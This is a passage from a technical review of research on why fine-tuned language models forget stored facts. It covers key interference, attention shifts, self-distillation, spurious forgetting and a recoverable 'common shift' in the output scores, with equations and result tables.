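The researchers varied how closely the new names resembled the old ones while keeping the question, the answers and the number of facts the same. The damage rose with each step in similarity, which is good evidence that this resemblance strongly affects forgetting.

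### From one step to a million facts

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with the same linear memory. When a model learns many facts with different answers, their pushes on an old fact partly cancel. What remains behaves like a random walk, so it grows with the square root of

$$Q = \sum_j (e_j \cdot e_{\text{old}})^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over the new facts. If m is the right answer's lead over its closest competitor before fine-tuning, the probability of forgetting the old fact is roughly

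$$g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{Q/d}}\right),$$

where d is the number of dimensions and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old fact and the learning rate. It should decrease with the old fact's lead.

Another of their results agrees with the prediction about the lead. Accuracy fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, on facts the model had recalled less reliably before fine-tuning, and by about 13 points on facts it had recalled reliably.

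The formula works less well for comparing sets with different numbers of facts. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers give a Q of at least 200,000. Ten thousand recombined names can't give more than 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the recombined names. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is shared by all text in the model and does little harm. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use the similarities only to rank the four kinds of name.

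Two assumptions behind the formula also fail in the experiments. The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the invented places share a limited list of countries. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but the model's internal vectors for known places moved by about 5%, measured by cosine distance, while the model learned the question format. They moved by about 11% when the model also learned facts about name-like places, but stayed near 5% when the new places had identifiers. Some of the damage may therefore come from changes to the old keys, which the linear memory does not include.

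### Is the model full, or has it learned to guess?

Adding facts about a million identifiers did little damage to old facts, so adding that many doesn't in itself displace others. If space had run short, the new facts would have pushed out old ones whatever the names looked like. But this was a mild test of capacity, because the new facts take up little space. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million facts need about 7.6 million bits. Even at half a bit per weight, the low end of what Nguyen and colleagues measured, a model with 1.5 billion weights can hold about 100 times as much.

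The biography model lost most of the facts it had stored within a few hundred steps, and this is harder to explain by a lack of space. The attributes of its 64,000 people amount to about 3.8 million bits, and the model has 44 million weights outside the embeddings, so it had plenty of room.

Capacity may matter more in models that have stored far more text relative to their size. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune, which fits the capacity explanation. But larger models usually also have more dimensions, which reduces interference, so interference could explain this result too.

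Gekhman and colleagues favour a different explanation. Training a model on answers it doesn't know may teach it to produce answers without relying on stored knowledge, even for questions it could have answered. In support of this, they found that the damage spread to seven relations that were not in the training data. For example, training on where a place is located could harm answers about who founded a company. The effect was weaker on these relations, with a coefficient of −3.0, compared with −8.3 on the trained relations.

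This explanation does not easily explain the results with identifiers, because training rewards an answer to every question in both of Kaplan and colleagues' conditions. However, a model could learn to guess only about places with ordinary-looking names. Interference could also explain the spread to other relations, because the names of companies and places can have overlapping keys whatever the question is.

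In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set where half of the facts were unknown.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Passes | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | Best stopping point | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| The true answers | 50 | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
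| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% |

With the new labels, accuracy on answered questions no longer fell during long training. But that figure leaves out known facts that the model now answers with "I don't know". The last column counts these as losses, and its decline shrank from 4.2 points to 1.9. Part of the damage therefore seems to depend on training the model to state facts it doesn't know. The linear memory could produce a similar result, because learning one shared response requires less new information than learning thousands of separate answers.

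### Does the model pay less attention to the name?

Forgetting errors could also occur while the old facts remain in the weights, if the model attends less to the subject. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) analyses this possibility in a one-layer transformer. All the fine-tuning facts had appeared in pretraining, but some much more often than others. The paper defines a fact's salience as how strongly the subject's token supports the right answer, and proves a lower bound on salience that grows in proportion to how often the fact appeared.

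Suppose the model has to name someone's occupation. The person's token supports "journalist", the right answer, with strength s, while the word "occupation" favours "actor" by 2. If a share α of the attention goes to the person and the rest to "occupation", the model answers correctly only if

$$\alpha s > 2(1-\alpha).$$

With equal attention, a fact's strength s has to exceed 2 for the model to recall it. If the person gets only 20% of the attention, s has to exceed 8. After this change, the model still recalls a fact with strength 10 but not one with strength 4, even though the weaker fact's entry in memory is intact.

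Fine-tuning shifts attention towards whichever token better supports the right answer. That token is the name for a well-known person, but it may be "occupation" for a little-known one, since that word is at least associated with common jobs. The word appears in every question about occupations, so a training step on one little-known person lowers the attention to everybody's name. Ghosal and colleagues proved that in their model each such step moves attention in the same direction for all subjects.

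They then tested the prediction on Llama-7B with questions about countries, sports and occupations. One training set asked about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones, but the answers in both were always "USA", "soccer" and "actor". On test questions with other answers, the model scored 44.5% after training on the popular subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. Its attention to the subject was also weaker after training on the obscure ones. Both scores were well above its 20.1% without fine-tuning, so training on obscure facts helped less but did not make the model worse overall.

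Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar shift with entirely new facts. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes. When all the questions about one attribute were about unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. The model also paid less attention to names than a model fine-tuned only on known people. Ending the training with a small batch of known facts restored much of the attention to names and much of the accuracy, even for attributes the batch did not cover.

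These findings seem to conflict with the stable attention in the biography model. The training format may explain the difference. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of biographies the model had already trained on, so it had already learned which words to attend to. In the other two studies, the model was still learning to answer questions, and the facts in training could influence which words it learned to attend to. Dang and colleagues also found that training on known facts increases attention to names, so attention may be lower after training on new facts partly because this increase didn't occur.

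Dang and colleagues reduced the errors by penalising changes in the output of the attention layers. That output also depends on the feed-forward layers below them, so the penalty would limit harmful changes there too. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the attention account than it appears.

Another of their results is consistent with both the interference and attention explanations. The damage to a related task depended mainly on how many words its text shared with the training task. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on versions that shared about 90% or more of their tokens, and by 6 to 7 points on versions that shared just over half. Whether the meaning was the same made little difference. Interference could explain this if the wording of a question is part of its key, because questions that share words would then have overlapping keys.

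Attention changes can't be the main cause in Kaplan and colleagues' runs, because the damage was just as large with the attention weights frozen.

### Staying close to earlier outputs

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting with self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving its probabilities away from the copy's. This method doesn't require the pretraining data.

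| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation ended about 2 points below the peak of 93%, compared with 15 points for standard fine-tuning. The linear memory suggests why a penalty on the weights helps less. Such a penalty limits all changes equally, including harmless ones, while a penalty on the probabilities acts on the scores that determine the answer. Limiting the probability penalty to the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probabilities worked almost as well in the test with name-like places. Using 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

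A model can learn new facts while staying close to a copy that gets them wrong, because the penalty for differing from the copy only weakens the new answer. With the settings used here, if the copy puts all its probability on a single wrong token, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of about 63%, which is enough to rank it first. In the example with Milan and Bergadena, this is also well below the 92% at which the memory would lose Milan.

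Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, because most fine-tuning data does not consist of short factual questions. They tested recall on 229 facts that the model had known reliably. They measured the quality of the model's responses by having another language model compare them with reference responses.

| Method | Recall, change from the best score in any run | Recall, change from before fine-tuning | Responses preferred to the reference |
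|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | −7.4 points | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | −1.7 points | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Training attention only | −0.9 points | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's responses won 38.8% of the comparisons. All three methods raised that share, and only standard fine-tuning left recall lower than before. After standard fine-tuning, the model recalled six fewer of the 229 facts than it had at the start, and 13 fewer than after self-distillation. The methods rank in the same order as in the larger experiments, but the Alpaca test is too small to show how much forgetting to expect from ordinary instruction data.

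## Are forgotten facts erased or only hidden?

A model that stops giving the right answer may still have that answer stored in its weights. To test this, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*). Within 150 steps of training on the new questions, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

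They then took checkpoints from this last stage, trained each for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the final one. One person's attributes can't be inferred from another's, so the extra training could not have taught the model the test answers.

Zheng and colleagues called this spurious forgetting, meaning that performance drops although the knowledge survives. They think the model loses its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a task, and trace this loss mainly to the lowest layers. Final accuracy on the original people rose from 11% to 44% when they froze the embeddings and the seven lowest layers and stopped training once the model had learned the new answers. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Even then, the model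 could not use some of the knowledge that the recovery test had found.

### Recall that returns without replay

In that test, the model needed some training on the original people. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a case where recall partly returns while the model trains only on new facts.

The researchers trained an 8-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on two sets of 2,000 invented people, A and B, until it recalled all their attributes. They had randomly split the possible values of each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, into two halves, one for people in A and the other for people in B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people.

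When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. Recall of A then partly recovered, even though no one from A appeared in the training data, and later declined again.

Even at the lowest point, the right answer ranked first within A's half of the answers for 86% of the facts about A. The model had mostly kept the order within that half, but it now ranked answers from the other half higher.

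### A memory with three ingredients

The researchers reproduced the collapse, recovery and later erosion in a small associative memory. Each fact i has the key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i ,$$

where μ is a vector of length 1 that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random vector of length 1 specific to the fact, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the shared part. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds to the wording common to all sentences about an attribute, and the specific part to the person's name. Any two keys overlap by about α.

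A matrix $W_1$ turns the key into a hidden vector $h_i = W_1 k_i$. A normalisation layer rescales this vector to a fixed length, and a second matrix, $W_2$, turns the result into a score for each answer. In the main simulations, α is 0.5 and the 32 possible answers are split into two halves. A, B and the new set contain 128 facts each, and the new answers all lie in B's half.

The full pattern appears only if the keys share a part, the new answers lie in one half, and the network has a normalisation layer.

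| Change to the memory | Recall of A during training on the new facts |
|---|---|
| None | Collapses, partly recovers, then erodes |
| Smaller α | Collapses more slowly, until only a gradual decline remains |
| New answers from both halves | Declines gradually |
| No normalisation, or a ReLU in its place | Collapses and never recovers |

### Why the old facts move together

Let $\delta_b$ be the error of a new fact b, meaning the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden vector. A training step moves that vector against the error. As in the example with Milan and Bergadena, it also moves the vectors of old facts in proportion to the overlap between the keys. Since this overlap is about α for every pair, the hidden vector $h_a$ of any old fact changes at a rate of approximately

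$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta ,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error over the new facts. The right-hand side contains nothing specific to the old fact, so all the old vectors move in the same direction at the same speed. This is the common shift.

The average error is large at first because the model spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves, while all the right answers lie in one. Every new fact therefore pushes probability towards that half. If the new answers came from both halves, these pushes would largely cancel.

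Suppose James is in A and was born in Shanghai. The model gives Shanghai a score of 5 and Osaka, which is in the same half of the cities, a score of 1. Cairo, which is in the other half, gets 0. If the common shift adds 6 to every city in Cairo's half, the model answers "Cairo", but Shanghai still scores 4 points higher than Osaka. Undoing the shift would restore the right answer without any training on James.

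The model also has to learn the new facts one by one, which takes longer. The error that all new facts share enters every hidden vector with weight α, while a single fact's own error enters its vector with a weight of one over the number of new facts. With an α of 0.5 and 128 new facts, the shared error has 64 times the weight of a single fact's own error. Recall of A therefore collapses before the model has learned many of the new answers.

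### Why training reverses the shift

Normalisation fixes the length of each hidden vector, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies the fact. Let s be the length of the common shift, σ the length of the individual part of a new fact's vector, and d the number of dimensions. If s and σ are the same for all new facts, then approximately

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}} .$$

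The shared margin $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. The individual margin $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the bracket is positive, so the shift grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The next table uses made-up values with σ = 1 to show how the sign changes.

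| Stage of training on new facts | s | $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ | $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ | Bracket | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions spread over both halves | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Grows |
| Right half, but wrong answers | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Grows |
| Individual parts favour the right answers | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | Shrinks |
| Almost no errors left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stops |

At first, the shift lowers the loss by helping the model choose the correct half, and later by outweighing individual parts that point to wrong answers. Once these parts point to the correct answers, outweighing them raises the loss, so training reduces the shift. Old and new facts share the shift, so reducing it also restores the model's recall of facts about A. Without normalisation, the equation becomes $ds/dt = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, and nothing reduces the shift.

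The last row gives one reason recovery is incomplete. The force that reverses the shift disappears along with the errors on the new facts, so some of the shift remains. The second matrix also becomes biased toward the new answers, and training does not reverse this bias. Freezing this matrix raised the recovered recall of A from 56% to 61%.

### Subtracting the shift in a transformer

To test this explanation in the transformer, the researchers calculated the average change in the answer scores since the start of fine-tuning across all the facts in A about the same attribute. They then subtracted this average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline. The correction is the same for everyone in A, so it contains no information about who was born where, and that information must have survived in the model.

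The results were similar in a transformer with feed-forward layers, although its collapse was shallower.

| Facts about A | Attention only | With feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at the lowest point | 12% | 53% |
| Right answer ranks first within A's half, at the lowest point | 86% | 97% |
| Recall at the lowest point, common shift subtracted | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| Recall after 1,200 steps | 29% | 73% |

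The common shift causes only part of the collapse. When the researchers kept only the average change in the scores, recall fell less than in the trained model. The shift brings many old facts close to being forgotten, and small changes specific to each fact then make recall fail.

The timing also fits the equation, which ties the turning point to the individual margin. Across different learning rates and batch sizes, the lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the attention-only model recalled 36% to 44% of the new facts at that point in every case. With only 125 new people, it recalled 89% at the lowest point. This is still consistent with the equation, because the margin corresponds to a different accuracy when the number of facts changes. The theory does not explain why higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

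### Were feed-forward memories overwritten?

A collapse can occur in a model without feed-forward layers, and most of the affected facts can remain stored after it. These results revise the view of Zucchet and colleagues that rapid forgetting comes mainly from corrupted feed-forward memories.

The attention patterns in their model stayed stable, but what attention stores could still have changed a lot, because the patterns depend on the query and key weights, not on the value and output weights. In the attention-only transformer, restoring the value and output weights to their state before fine-tuning removed 84% of the common shift, while restoring the query and key weights removed 11%. In the model with feed-forward layers, the value and output weights together accounted for about half of the shift, and the feed-forward weights for about half.

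However, the new mechanism may not explain the earlier collapses. In the biographies used by Zucchet and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, old and new people shared the same lists of possible answers, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found only a gradual decline under that condition. The earlier models may have undergone a different common shift, perhaps towards answers that were frequent among the new people, or they may have changed in some other way. Subtracting the average score change in those models would show how much of their apparent forgetting came from a common shift that hid the facts.

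### One direction in a pretrained model

The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 facts about the real world. In some runs, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In others, they were about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

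Recall of the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%, because the training text taught the model to continue such prompts with an answer. Recall then fell in both runs.

The researchers edited the weights because old facts appear in many different prompts, which left no single set of scores to average and subtract. They removed the strongest component, the outer product with the largest singular value, from the total change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning. This component accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical update.

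| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The edit also removed some of what the model had learned about the new product facts, but it does not seem to have only returned the model to an earlier stage of training. When the edited model recalled 34% of the product facts, it recalled 88% of the old facts, whereas the unedited model recalled 73% of the old facts when it had learned as many product facts.

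Without the edit, old facts recovered only in the run with invented people. According to the researchers, an invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so the shared direction stops helping once the model has found the right group of answers. A product does give a clue (a car probably comes from a carmaker), so the shared direction keeps helping and training never reverses the shift.

This explanation rests on one model and two sets of facts that also differ in other ways. A run in which recall recovers can also still lose more facts overall. In the run with products, recall of old facts never recovered, but it fell much less in the first place, so the model recalled more old facts than in the other run at both steps in the table.

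### What stays lost

By step 400, recall in the run with invented people was 49 points below its level before fine-tuning. The edit restored 32 of those points. The other 17 may not be permanently lost, because the strongest component only approximates the common shift.

The erased part is easier to separate in the small memory, where the researchers could remove the shared part of the update exactly. After about 1,000 steps, the memory recalled 55% of the facts in A, and 91% with the shared part removed. The remaining 9% was lost to changes specific to each fact, which accumulate because no term in the equations counteracts them. When the memory gave a wrong answer about A, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. This resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar names.

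Preventing the collapse does not prevent this erosion. When the researchers removed the shared direction from every training step, recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% in ordinary training. Replay also reduced the collapse more than the erosion. When 16 of the 128 old facts in A were repeated, the lowest recall of the other 112 rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%.

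*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) reports almost the reverse for classifiers. A little replay preserved the internal features that separate the old classes, but repairing the outputs required much more replay. The results may differ because examples of a class share features, so replaying a few protects the rest, whereas replaying one person's birthplace does little to preserve another's.

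Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, also found a fast loss of access followed by slower damage. They trained a transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before the deterioration, but relearning was much harder afterwards.

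In experiments with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues traced the slow loss of representations to noise from random batches. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, so after t steps a weight has moved by about ηt if the direction is consistent, but only by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if the directions are random. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time a consistent change takes to cover a given distance and quadruple the time random drift takes. The loss of access scaled with the learning rate like a consistent change, and the loss of representations scaled like random drift.

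A strong enough penalty for moving away from the original weights preserved the representations throughout the run. Kaplan and colleagues gained little from a similar penalty, but their model also had to learn new facts.
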